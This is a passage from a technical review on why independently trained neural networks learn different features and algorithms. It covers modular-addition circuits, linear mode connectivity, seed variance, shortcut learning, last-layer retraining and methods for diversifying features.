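The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because two networks can share a first stage and still differ in how they process its output. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues mostly compared what enters the first layer of neurons, while Zhong and colleagues looked at the final scores. A Pizza network's score for the correct answer depended strongly on a − b, while the Clock network's depended on it only weakly.

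McCracken and colleagues propose a more abstract description that covers all these networks. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a whole number from 0 to 90 from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. For example, only 10 leaves remainders of 3 and 10. Each remainder narrows the answer down to a group of numbers, and only one number is in both groups.

A frequency does something similar but less exact. At p = 113 and k = 14, numbers that are 8 apart are neighbours on the circle, so a neuron might respond to sums of 50, 58 and 66 but not to 51. Neurons with other frequencies respond to other groups, and only the correct answer is near the centre of a responding group at every frequency. McCracken and colleagues also proved that m random frequencies separate the correct answer from all the others by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

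m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, four random frequencies have at least an even chance of a gap larger than 0.4, and a modulus ten times as large needs only about two more. The number of frequencies that their networks learned did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

This makes a strong case for a canonical algorithm at a high level of abstraction. But the description fits so many networks partly because it omits details such as which frequencies a network uses and how its confidence depends on a − b. McCracken and colleagues compare the algorithm to a search method that one programmer implements with a linked list and another with a queue. Whether these implementations count as one algorithm or two depends on the purpose of the description.

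### Combining permutations

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extends the task from addition to other groups, which are sets of operations that combine in a consistent way. Its main example is the group of 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network receives two rearrangements, a and b, and must output the single rearrangement ab that has the same effect as applying both, one after the other.

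Mathematicians can represent such operations as matrices, so that multiplying the matrices for a and b gives the matrix for ab. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks do this too, and that they score each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix for ab followed by the reverse of c. This trace is largest when c = ab. In modular addition the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the Clock is a special case of this method.

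A group's basic representations play the same role as the frequencies. The main network used two of the six useful ones. One shows only whether a rearrangement is even or odd, which narrows 120 candidates to 60. The other describes each rearrangement by a four-by-four matrix. The traces of these two explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores, and removing the rest did not change the loss.

Other seeds and settings gave different representations, a different number of them, or a different order of learning. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that networks share general principles but not specific features, which they call weak universality. The relabelling argument can't explain this variety because these representations have matrices of different sizes and are not interchangeable, so chance apparently affected what the networks learned even without an exact tie between representations.

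Stander and colleagues (2024) then examined networks trained under the same conditions and reached a different conclusion about the algorithm. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander's team found neurons that respond to cosets, such as the 24 rearrangements that move the second object to fourth place, but no general method of multiplying matrices. Chughtai and colleagues had supported their own account by examining the weights, the activations and the effects of removing components. Since two careful teams disagreed about a network with one hidden layer, even a close fit to the scores does not establish which algorithm produced them.

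### One function, arranged differently inside

Networks can also differ in how many neurons learn a feature. Wang (2026), in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, constructed two networks that compute the same function at the start of training and the same function at the end. Each has eight neurons that begin with identical contributions to the output and must learn a single feature. In one network all eight learn it and contribute an eighth of the output each, while in the other only one neuron learns it and the contributions of the other seven shrink to zero.

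The networks differ only in the scale of their initial weights. Multiplying a rectified linear neuron's output weight by 10 and dividing its input weights by 10 leaves its contribution the same but changes how fast it learns. In Wang's example, the favoured neuron at first turns towards the feature about 65,000 times as readily as the others. It soon removes almost all of the error, which amounts to gradient starvation between neurons instead of features. The proof covers one feature and normally distributed inputs.

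The training method can have a similar effect. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks with 256 neurons in each hidden layer on addition modulo 31. They measured the strength aⱼ of each first-layer neuron's outgoing weights and calculated the effective number of neurons as

(Σaⱼ)² / Σaⱼ²

The effective number of neurons is 256 if all the neurons are equally strong and 1 if only one is active. Standard training with the Adam optimiser gave about 154. Rescaling the gradients so that every neuron received an equally strong learning signal raised it to 254. All the networks that generalised used the same trigonometric method, whatever the training rule. The effective number of neurons depended on the rule but varied little between seeds.

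Accuracy on unseen pairs fell from 99.8% to 97.6%, so the functions were not quite identical. In a second experiment, Sager and colleagues switched the rule after the network had learned the task, and the computation spread to more neurons without any loss of accuracy. Networks that used more neurons were more robust to random deletions. Those that used fewer learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using neurons that had been idle.

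In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) train networks to decide whether all four conditions are true in at least one of several groups. A neuron can detect a group if it has positive weights for all four of its conditions, a pattern the researchers call a code. In one run, the full network reached an accuracy of 97.8%. They then kept only the largest quarter of its weights, reset these to their initial values and trained again. The second network reached 96.3% with a very different set of codes, often using a different neuron to detect the same group. Given these accuracies, the two networks disagree on between 1.5% and 5.9% of inputs.

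### Recurrent networks trained by the thousand

Huang and Rajan (2026) measured the spread of solutions on a larger scale in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*. They trained 3,400 recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry an internal state from each step to the next. The four training tasks included remembering a value during a delay and tracking a position from a series of movements. Within each condition, they compared 50 networks that had reached about the same training error.

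They compared the networks at three levels. For behaviour, they tested them on sequences twice as long as those in training. For dynamics, they compared how the internal states change over time, and for weights, they measured the distance between weight matrices after finding the best relabelling of the neurons. Four factors changed the spread:

| Change | Spread in behaviour | Spread in dynamics | Spread in weights |
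|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | lower | lower | higher |
| Stronger feature learning | higher | lower | higher |
| More neurons | lower | lower | lower |
| Penalty that favours sparse or simple weights | lower | lower | lower |

Harder tasks have fewer workable solutions, which would explain why the networks' dynamics become more alike. The weights may diverge because training has to move them further from their random starting values. To test the effect of network size, Huang and Rajan held the strength of feature learning constant, since larger networks otherwise tend to change their features less.

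The second row matters most for interpreting networks. Networks that learned their features more strongly had more similar dynamics, but they behaved less alike on longer sequences. Huang and Rajan suspect that these networks overfitted the training task. Two networks that look alike inside on familiar inputs can still compute different functions on unfamiliar ones. This can't happen in modular addition once a researcher has tested all the pairs, because no unfamiliar inputs remain.

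### A test for a shared algorithm

Most of these disputes are about when two networks count as running the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a criterion that does not require a description of either algorithm. Under this criterion, two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

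To apply it, they take two networks and create variants of each by altering components that do not affect its behaviour on the task. A variant should still run the original algorithm. They then check whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network, where "closer" means that a linear transformation converts one set into the other more accurately. If the two networks share an algorithm, the variant should be closer only about half the time. With two comparisons in each of n rounds, and s cases in which the variant was closer, the score is

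1 − |s/n − 1|

The score is 1 if the variant is closer exactly half the time and 0 if it is always closer.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task for which they knew the algorithms. They built six transformers by hand to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and generated 100 variants of each. Four of the six sort the list and two count. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Different sorting methods averaged 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with the counting methods. The score therefore reflects how similar two algorithms are as well as whether they match.

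The method works only if researchers already know which components are irrelevant, since they need to know this to create the variants. It may also be too strict for modular addition, because no linear transformation turns waves of frequency 14 into waves of frequency 2. Two of Nanda and colleagues' networks that share no frequency would therefore probably score low, although most researchers would say they run the same algorithm with different settings.

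### From toy tasks to large models

The five sets of frequencies disprove the general claim that networks with identical functions must use the same features. But a toy task cannot show how often such networks use different features elsewhere. Modular addition is also unusual because its features are exactly equally useful and, unlike wheels and windows, can never conflict.

Nanda and colleagues point out that their network solves one task with a single circuit, and that analysing even this circuit took a lot of manual work. Large models perform many tasks at once, using more and larger circuits. Bebchuk and Shavit compare their own results to a drug that cures cancer in mice.

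The most direct evidence of transfer comes from Sun and Toneva, who applied their method to language models completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier studies had found that Pythia models of all sizes solve this task with similar circuits, and that GPT-2 models use a different one. The method's scores agreed with those findings, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them. On this task, an explanation of the Pythia model with 160 million parameters should therefore also hold for the one with 2.8 billion. However, the models within each family have closely related architectures and training, so this is evidence that models of different sizes can learn the same algorithm, not that every large model would learn it.

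## Experiments that alter the training history

Comparing finished networks can show that two runs differ, but not what in their training history caused the difference, or when. In Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, the initial weights already determine which features a network will learn. To test claims like this, researchers copy a network partway through training, change one thing for one copy, and train both to the end.

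### The straight line between two networks

These experiments need a way to tell whether two copies reached the same kind of solution, and a common one is to mix their weights. If W₁ and W₂ are the two lists of weights, the networks on the straight line between them have weights αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, with α between 0 and 1. If E is a network's error rate, the barrier between the two networks is

barrier = max E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − ½ · [E(W₁) + E(W₂)]

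where the maximum is over all values of α. If both networks err on 8% of images and the worst mixture errs on 90%, the barrier is 82 points. Two networks with a barrier close to zero are linearly connected, a property known as linear mode connectivity. Curved paths of low loss seem to exist between almost any two trained networks, so only the straight line separates some pairs from others. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, argues that the common theories do not explain why networks connect in this way.

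Two networks can compute the same function and still have a barrier between them. For example, a network with two neurons can compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x. Swapping the neurons leaves the function unchanged, but averaging the original weights with the swapped ones makes every weight zero, so the network halfway between them always outputs 0. This is less of a problem for two copies of one network, because their neurons start out in the same order.

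The absence of a barrier also doesn't prove that two networks use the same features. For example, a linear model could score the matching cues A and B from the first section as w₁A + w₂B. With weights (1, 0) it uses only A, and with (0, 1) it uses only B. Since A equals B in every training example, every weighted average of these two weight settings gives the same correct score in training, so the barrier is zero.

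### When the outcome becomes fixed

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained a network for t steps, made two copies, and finished training each with a different image order and different random alterations to the images. They repeated this for many values of t, and counted the copies as connected if the barrier on test images was below two percentage points.

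| Network | Training images | Share of training after which copies end up connected |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | handwritten digits | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

When the copies separated at the start of training, the error of the mixtures rose to the level of random guessing for every network except LeNet. The initial weights therefore determined where the other networks ended up only in combination with the first part of training.

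Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, which could have produced the same pattern. Frankle and colleagues checked this on the two CIFAR-10 networks by giving every pair of copies a full-length training run, and the barriers hardly changed. The point at which a network becomes stable depends on whether the barriers are measured on test or training images. On training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any point they tested.

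Pruning experiments also suggest that the early steps of training matter. Frankle and colleagues removed all but 1.5% of the weights of a trained VGG-16, reset the remaining ones to their initial values and trained again. The small network's accuracy was 2.8 points lower than the full network's. When they instead reset the weights to their values from early in training, the small network could match the full one. According to the review *Model Merging* (2026), linearly connected solutions from the same initial weights share the same successful small network.

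Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested how small a difference can separate two training runs. They slightly changed the weights of one copy of a network, then trained both copies on the same images in the same order. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start was enough to produce a barrier between the copies. The same changes had much less effect when made only 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through training, only very large changes, about a tenth the size of the initial weights, still produced a barrier.

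Kwok and colleagues tried a standard method for matching neurons, which can partly reduce the barriers between networks with different initial weights. It did not reduce the barriers between the copies at all, which suggested to them that the copies' neurons had not simply changed places. Copies with higher barriers between them also had less similar activations near the output. Training was more stable with a longer warmup, the period when the learning rate gradually increases, and with larger batches or a wider and shallower network. Combining a longer warmup with a wider and shallower network still did not remove the barriers for changes made at the start of training.

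This sensitivity is hard to reconcile with a simple race between features. In Allen-Zhu and Li's equation, a tiny change to one weight would change the winner only if two features started almost level. Real training may amplify small differences in ways the theory leaves out. Alternatively, copies on opposite sides of a barrier may still select mostly the same features. Kwok and colleagues did not test which image properties their networks used.

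### Separate regions and different features

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) looked for a link between loss barriers and the features that models use. They studied the 100 BERT models of McCoy and colleagues, which scored almost the same on MNLI but very differently on HANS. For each pair of models, they measured the loss on 512 MNLI examples at regular intervals along the straight line between the two models' weights.

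They used a stricter measure than the ordinary barrier, the highest barrier on any stretch of the line. Suppose the loss at five points along the line is 0.50, 0.30, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.50. The loss never exceeds that of the end points, so the ordinary barrier is zero, but the stretch between the two dips has a barrier of 0.15. Grouping the models by this measure gave two clusters:

| | Larger group (88 models) | Smaller group (12 models) |
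|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on MNLI | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Accuracy on HANS pairs that share words but where the second sentence does not follow | 30.1% | 9.6% |

The smaller group mostly ignored sentence structure and relied on shared words. The larger group was more sensitive to structure but used a different shortcut, treating any complete clause of the first sentence as implied by it. This shortcut gives the wrong answer for "If the dog barked, the cat ran" and "The dog barked", and models that did well on such pairs tended to belong to the smaller group. The clusters therefore seem to reflect different features, not just differences in model quality.

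Juneja and colleagues also followed models during fine-tuning on a second task, which was to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. Models near the boundary between the groups sometimes drifted into the larger group, but those near the centre of a group became more firmly part of it. Longer training would therefore not have moved most models to the other set of features.

Several results limit how far this generalises. The groups also differed in ordinary accuracy, and on the question task this difference was clearer than the one on the harder test. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer, had barriers of similar size but no clear groups. The groups in BERT also mostly disappeared when the researchers trained the small classifier on top before the rest of the model. This gives all the runs a similar starting point, so the classifier's random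 initial weights may have contributed to the split.

The two kinds of BERT model differ mainly in their last layers. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, took the ten models with the best scores on the shared-word pairs and the ten with the worst. They joined the first layers of one model to the remaining layers of another and measured accuracy on MNLI. Joining models of the same kind barely reduced accuracy at any layer. Joining models of different kinds reduced it a little in the early layers, but a lot once more than about three quarters of the layers came from the first model. The early layers may be similar partly because all the models share the same pretraining.

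To ensure that networks learned different features, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, added to CIFAR-10 photographs a small box whose position indicated the class. Networks trained with the boxes relied on them, while networks trained without them used the photographs themselves. A simple curved path of low loss connected the two kinds of network, but loss rose along the straight line between them, even after the researchers matched the neurons.

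Lubana and colleagues call two networks mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave their performance unaffected. They conjecture that two networks that are not linearly connected, even after allowing for symmetries such as neuron swaps, must be mechanistically dissimilar. They prove this only for a simplified case with one hidden layer. Mechanistically dissimilar networks can still be linearly connected, as in the linear model with cues A and B, and Lubana and colleagues note that this can happen when the networks use different features that are about equally complex.

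The conjecture is difficult to test on natural photographs because how similar two networks appear depends on which changes to the images the researcher tries. Two networks with a barrier between them could respond alike to every change tested and still differ in some untested property. If the conjecture is right, changing one weight at the start of training would be enough to change which features a ResNet-20 uses. Jordan's finding that errors on different CIFAR-10 images are nearly independent across runs suggests that any such changes in features are mostly small. A barrier is therefore a reason to look for different features, though it is a poor measure of how much they differ.

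### Initial weights, data order and noise

A seed usually sets several kinds of randomness at once. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, separated them in image generators trained on ImageNet. Each run draws random initial weights, a random image order, and fresh noise added at each training step. The researchers varied one of these at a time over 24 or 25 runs. They scored each generator by its Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much a large set of generated images differs statistically from real ones. Lower scores are better, and the average was about 35.

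| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of FID | Share of the full standard deviation | Share of the full variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.438 | 100% | 100% |
| Noise only | 0.336 | 77% | 59% |
| Initial weights only | 0.294 | 67% | 45% |
| Data order only | 0.221 | 51% | 25% |
| None | 0.047 | 11% | 1% |

With so few runs, each standard deviation is uncertain by about 14%, so the difference between the effects of noise and initial weights could be due to chance. The three variances add up to 129% of the total. The excess over 100% could also be due to chance, but it is to be expected if the effect of one source depends on the others, because more than one of the variances would then include the shared effect.

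In a second experiment, Dufour and colleagues combined ten sets of initial weights with 15 pairings of data order and noise. Most sets ranked among the best three in some pairings and the worst three in others. The set with the best average came first in only 5 of the 15 pairings, though the one with the worst average came last in 8. The average correlation between the rankings from two different pairings was 0.36. Initial weights can thus be somewhat good or bad in general, but their effect depends heavily on the data order and noise.

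These results concern only image quality, so two generators with the same FID could have learned different features. The runs in the last row of the table used identical seeds and differed only in how their processors rounded numbers. Their weights typically ended up 5–6% apart, but their scores were nearly the same.

There is less evidence that data order alone can change which rule a classifier learns. The 100 BERT models differed in both data order and the initial weights of the classifier on top. Juneja and colleagues also fine-tuned 48 copies of BERT to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and only the data order seems to have differed between these runs. One copy had large barriers between it and the others. It also scored highest on sentences from unfamiliar sources, 2.6 standard deviations above the average of the rest. The best of 48 similar models would typically score about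 2.2 standard deviations above average, so the score alone is weak evidence that this copy learned a different rule, but it is more suggestive that the same copy was exceptional in both ways.

### Training data that change the rule

Changing the mixture of training data has a much clearer effect. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained networks to turn statements into questions, using training questions that fit both the correct rule and the wrong rule of moving the first auxiliary verb. They also trained the networks to copy statements unchanged, and varied only the statements to be copied.

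Some of the statements had a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "The dog that can bark will sleep". Others had the clause at the end, as in "The dog will chase the cat that can run". When none of the copied statements had an interrupting clause, none of 50 seeds learned the correct rule for questions. When all of them had one, most seeds learned it. All the networks scored 100% on ordinary test questions. Data from another task therefore determined which of two equally accurate rules most networks learned. Qin and colleagues suggest that interrupting clauses force a network to keep track of sentence structure, because the nearest noun is no longer a reliable guide to the subject.

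Mixtures of the two kinds of statement left more to chance. To measure how much a network changed its behaviour during training, Qin and colleagues tested it every 2,000 steps on sentences where the rules conflict, and averaged the changes in accuracy:

TV = (1/|T|) · Σ |Accₜ − Accₜ₋₁|

where T is the set of tests. Runs with a low value ended at either 0% or 100%, so they had settled on one rule. Other runs kept swinging between the rules, although their accuracy on ordinary questions remained stable. For these runs, there was no early point after which the rule was fixed. The stable regions that Frankle and colleagues found early in training therefore do not guarantee that a network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs has stopped changing.

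The variety of the data mattered too. Qin and colleagues varied the number of sentence structures while keeping the number of statements constant. With fewer than 5 structures, the networks applied the correct rule only to structures they had seen. With 5 to 20, training was often unstable. With at least 50, the networks reliably learned the correct rule for all structures. But when 99% of the statements had the extra clause at the end, greater variety in the remaining 1% made the networks settle on the wrong rule. Variety thus made the networks more consistent, while the most common type of sentence determined which rule they followed.

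In a follow-up with twice as many training steps, Zhao and colleagues found that average accuracy on the conflicting sentences rose from almost zero to about 80% when 10% of the statements had interrupting clauses, but networks trained with some seeds still scored 0%. Even when all the statements had interrupting clauses, a few seeds produced networks that learned the wrong rule.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trained 79 transformers on the same kind of task and also found one group for each rule. It concludes that a model either follows a rule or doesn't, rather than following it to some degree. The stable runs of Qin and colleagues fit this conclusion, but their unstable runs often ended somewhere between the rules.

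### What earlier training leaves behind

Pretraining usually makes later training more predictable. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks could withstand changes to their weights orders of magnitude larger than randomly initialised networks could. The effect depended on the tasks. Networks trained first on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and then on the ten of CIFAR-10 were more stable than networks trained in the opposite order.

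More pretraining sometimes led to larger barriers. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000 steps of pretraining. On two of the five language tasks, the version with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. They saw a similar effect when they fine-tuned OLMo, a larger language model, on mathematics problems. They suspect that the models had fitted the pretraining data too closely, which made them fragile.

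Networks can also keep relying on a shortcut learned in pretraining, even after fine-tuning teaches them to recognise objects without it. Lubana and colleagues pretrained networks on photographs, 60% of which contained a box indicating the correct answer, then fine-tuned them on 2,500 photographs without boxes. At a medium learning rate, the networks reached 75.7% accuracy on photographs without boxes, but accuracy fell to 23.6% when the researchers added a box in a random position. When they replaced the photograph and kept the box, the networks still gave the answer indicated by the box 83.4% of the time. A network that ignored the boxes would have given that answer about 10% of the time.

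## Attempts to make networks use more features

The networks that Lubana and colleagues fine-tuned had learned a useful feature but gave it too little weight. Other networks may never learn such a feature at all. Most of the methods researchers have tried for making networks use more features can fix only one of these two faults, so whether a method works helps show which fault a network had.

### Refitting the last layer

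The last layer of a typical classifier scores each class with a weighted sum of the activations it receives. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks in the ordinary way, then replaced this layer with one fitted to a small set of examples in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. They kept all the other weights fixed, so the new layer could only reweight the features the network already computed.

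Their main example was Waterbirds, in which the network has to tell landbirds from waterbirds in pictures with a land or water background. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures. The table shows accuracy on whichever combination of label and shortcut the network handled worst:

| Task | Shortcut | Original network | New last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
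| Hair colour of celebrities | gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| Toxic comments | mention of a demographic group | 55.6% | 70.1% |

The activations must therefore have contained much more information about the birds than the original last layer used. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, applied the same test to networks trained with methods designed to prevent shortcuts. Ordinary networks had features about as good as those of the specially trained networks, which suggests that the methods mainly change how a network weighs its features.

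The network used the birds to some extent even before the refit. Kirichenko and colleagues placed the test birds on a plain grey background and tested the network without refitting it. A network that had never seen a bird on the wrong background classified 94% of these pictures correctly, but only 38.4% in its worst combination of bird and background. The network's output score for a whole picture was roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. As with the cat's fur and outline, a network can follow the stronger feature whenever the two conflict and still use the weaker one when it appears alone.

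The source of the bird features is less clear, because these networks had been pretrained on ImageNet. An ImageNet network that had not been trained on Waterbirds scored 88.7% with a new last layer. Without pretraining, refitting raised accuracy on the worst combination from 6.9% to only 53.9%, perhaps because Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000 training pictures. The hair-colour task is better evidence that ordinary training forms the neglected feature, since refitting raised accuracy on that task from 39.8% to 85.0% without pretraining.

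### Where refitting fails

Refitting cannot recover a feature that the network does not compute. Kirichenko and colleagues tested refitting on images that joined a digit to a car or truck. When the two halves always matched in training, the new layer recognised the vehicles about as well as a layer fitted to a network trained only on digits, which scored 61.4%. The network had apparently learned nothing about the vehicles. But when the halves did not match in 1% of the training images, the new layer recognised the vehicles almost as well as a network trained on the vehicle images alone. Gradient starvation would explain this, because the mismatched images continue to supply a gradient after the network has learned the digits.

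Refitting also had a limited effect on the preference for texture over shape. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer of an ImageNet network on pictures without their original textures. Among images whose shape and texture conflicted, the share it classified by shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. A network trained entirely on pictures without their original textures reached 81.4%, so refitting achieved about a fifth of the effect of full retraining.

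A network can also compute two features in a form that the last layer cannot separate. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) studied photographs of skin lesions in which nearly half of the benign cases, but none of the malignant ones, showed a coloured patch. Some neurons responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion when there was not. A new last layer has to keep or discard such a neuron as a whole. The evidence is heat maps of a few images, and Le and colleagues question how reliable such maps are.

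Refitting raised accuracy on malignant lesions without patches from 64.4% to 85.8%, but this may have little to do with patches. The original network did about as well on malignant lesions with a pasted patch (65.0%), so it was not treating the patch as a sign that a lesion was benign. Only about 12% of the training images were malignant, compared with half of those used for refitting, so the new layer may have classified more lesions as malignant. That would also explain why accuracy on benign lesions without patches fell from 94.3% to 77.7%.

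Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that the balance of the new data matters most. Earlier work had found that refitting helped even on held-out data with the same imbalance as the training data, but they found no improvement over ordinary training in that case. Two methods that seemed to work without group labels improved the balance indirectly, one of them by giving more weight to examples that the original network got wrong.

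### Joining separately trained networks

Features that one training run never forms might form in another. In *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, Zhang and Bottou (2022) trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet from different random seeds, concatenated their last activations, and fitted a linear classifier to the result for a new task, such as identifying species in the iNaturalist collection.

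| Source of the activations | Parameters | ImageNet | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 75.6% | 37.9% |
| One network, twice as wide | 94 million | 77.6% | 37.3% |
| One network, four times as wide | 375 million | 78.5% | 38.7% |
| Four ResNet-50s trained jointly | 94 million | 75.6% | 41.9% |
| Four ResNet-50s trained separately | 94 million | 78.2% | 46.6% |

The separately trained networks beat a single network of the same total size by nine points on species, but by less than one point on ImageNet. The number of activations does not explain this, since the network that is four times as wide supplies as many as the four ResNet-50s. According to Yunis, a 2025 study found that a single large network still does worse on new tasks than the smaller ones when it receives the same amount of computation.

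Zhang and Bottou define precisely what one network's features add to another's. Let C(Φ) be the lowest expected loss that any linear classifier can reach with the set of features Φ. Then Φ₁ contains information that is missing from Φ₂ if

C(Φ₁ ∪ Φ₂) < C(Φ₂)

Whether joining the features of several networks helps depends on the data. Suppose one network has learned cue A from the first section and another has learned cue B. The cues always match on the training data, so joining the features adds nothing there. If the label follows B in a new task and the cues conflict in 4% of cases, the first network alone gets those 4% wrong, while the joined features make it possible to get every case right.

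Single runs may never have learned these features, or may have learned them and then lost them. Zhang and Bottou saved five snapshots of a network during one run with a large learning rate and joined them. On tasks with few examples, the joined snapshots did about as well as five separate networks and much better than the best single snapshot. The network had therefore learned useful features during the run and later lost them.

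Weight decay seems to contribute to the loss of features. With a little weight decay, a network trained on CIFAR-10 scored 94.9% on that task, but a linear classifier on its activations reached only 29.2% on CIFAR-100. Without weight decay, the figures were 91.4% and 49.7%. For transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, the difference was only three points.

Joint training removes most of the benefit because each network no longer has to solve the task by itself. When Zhang and Bottou tested the networks in a jointly trained group separately, the best was up to 73 points more accurate than the worst.

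### Which features training leaves out

Refitting results suggest that networks learn features they don't use, and joining results suggest that they also miss useful features in the data. Both can be true because some features help a network fit the training labels much more than others. In Waterbirds, the background is misleading in 5% of pictures, so learning to recognize the bird as well lowers the training loss. Many details that distinguish plant and animal species presumably do little to separate the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, so a network can fit those classes without learning them.

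Joining recovers features that a run left out by chance but, like averaging, cannot recover features that every run neglects, such as the vehicles in the joined images. To get networks to use those features, researchers have to change the training.

### Training networks to disagree

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train a first network normally and then penalise a second one for agreeing with it on unlabelled data of another kind. The second network minimises

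(training loss) + α · average of −log[p₁(0) · p₂(1) + p₁(1) · p₂(0)]

where p₁(0) is the probability that the first network gives to label 0 on an unlabelled input, and so on. The expression in brackets is the probability that the two networks would give different answers if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities.

In the example with cues A and B, suppose the first network answers by A, and every rule gives its answer a probability of 99%. The unlabelled data contain the two inputs on which the cues conflict. The penalties for the second network are then:

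| Rule of the second network | A = 1, B = 0 | A = 0, B = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer A" | 3.92 | 3.92 | 3.92 |
| "Answer B" | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| "1 if both" | 0.02 | 3.92 | 1.97 |
| "1 if either" | 3.92 | 0.02 | 1.97 |

Because all four rules have the same training loss, even a small α makes "answer B" the best choice. Pagliardini and colleagues prove this for two equally predictive cues.

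In practice the result depends on the unlabelled data. On the joined digits and vehicles, ordinary networks scored 50.0% when only the vehicle indicated the right answer. The better network of a disagreeing pair scored 73.3% if the unlabelled images also showed cars and trucks, but 58.0% if they showed other things, such as frogs and cats. Pagliardini and colleagues point out that the method fails if telling the unlabelled data from the training data is easier than learning another feature, because the second network could then keep its original feature and reverse its answers on the unlabelled data.

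Lee, Yao and Finn (2022, *Diversify and Disambiguate*) raise the related objection that a function and its opposite disagree everywhere but use the same features. They train one network with several output layers and minimise the mutual information between the layers' answers, which measures how much one answer reveals about another. If all four combinations of A and B are equally common in the unlabelled data, "answer A" shares 1 bit with itself, 0.31 bits with "1 if both" and none with "answer B". But if A and B always differ in the data, "answer B" is the opposite of "answer A" and also shares 1 bit with it. The method therefore needs unlabelled data in which the cues sometimes match.

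Lee and colleagues tested the method on a version of Waterbirds from which they had removed every training picture with a conflicting background. They used 16 labelled pictures to choose the better of the two output layers, which reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. An ordinary ensemble of two networks reached 34.8%. Choosing the better of two ordinary networks in the same way gave only 36.0%, so both had apparently learned to rely on the background.

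A third method needs no unlabelled data during training. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) train a set of models and penalise them if their outputs respond to the same changes in the input. For a model that scores the cues as w₁A + w₂B, this response is the pair (w₁, w₂), so the models with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) incur no penalty. Pagliardini and colleagues object that the models share a fixed pretrained network, so the method cannot recover a feature that this network has discarded. Lee and colleagues' own version of the method scored 33.4% on the altered Waterbirds, no better than the ordinary ensemble.

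None of these methods can determine from the training data which of the resulting functions is right. Teney and colleagues state more generally that success on a different kind of data requires information beyond ordinary training examples. Lee and colleagues give the example of cows photographed on grass and camels on sand. One network may classify by animal and another by background, and a single labelled picture of a cow in the desert is enough to choose between them. In last-layer refitting, the balanced examples supply this information. Zhang and Bottou avoid the choice by keeping all the features until the new task is known.

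### Diversity without outside data

Yunis looked for a way to diversify features without any information about the test data. His first method assumes that a network's main features correspond to the largest components of its weight matrices. Each matrix can be written as a sum

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

in which v₁ is the input pattern that the layer amplifies most, v₂ the next, and so on. After training a network, he collected the top three patterns from each matrix as the columns of V. He then trained a new network and removed these directions from every gradient step:

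∇W ← ∇W(I − VVᵀ)

He also removed them from the weights, and added three new patterns to the list after each round.

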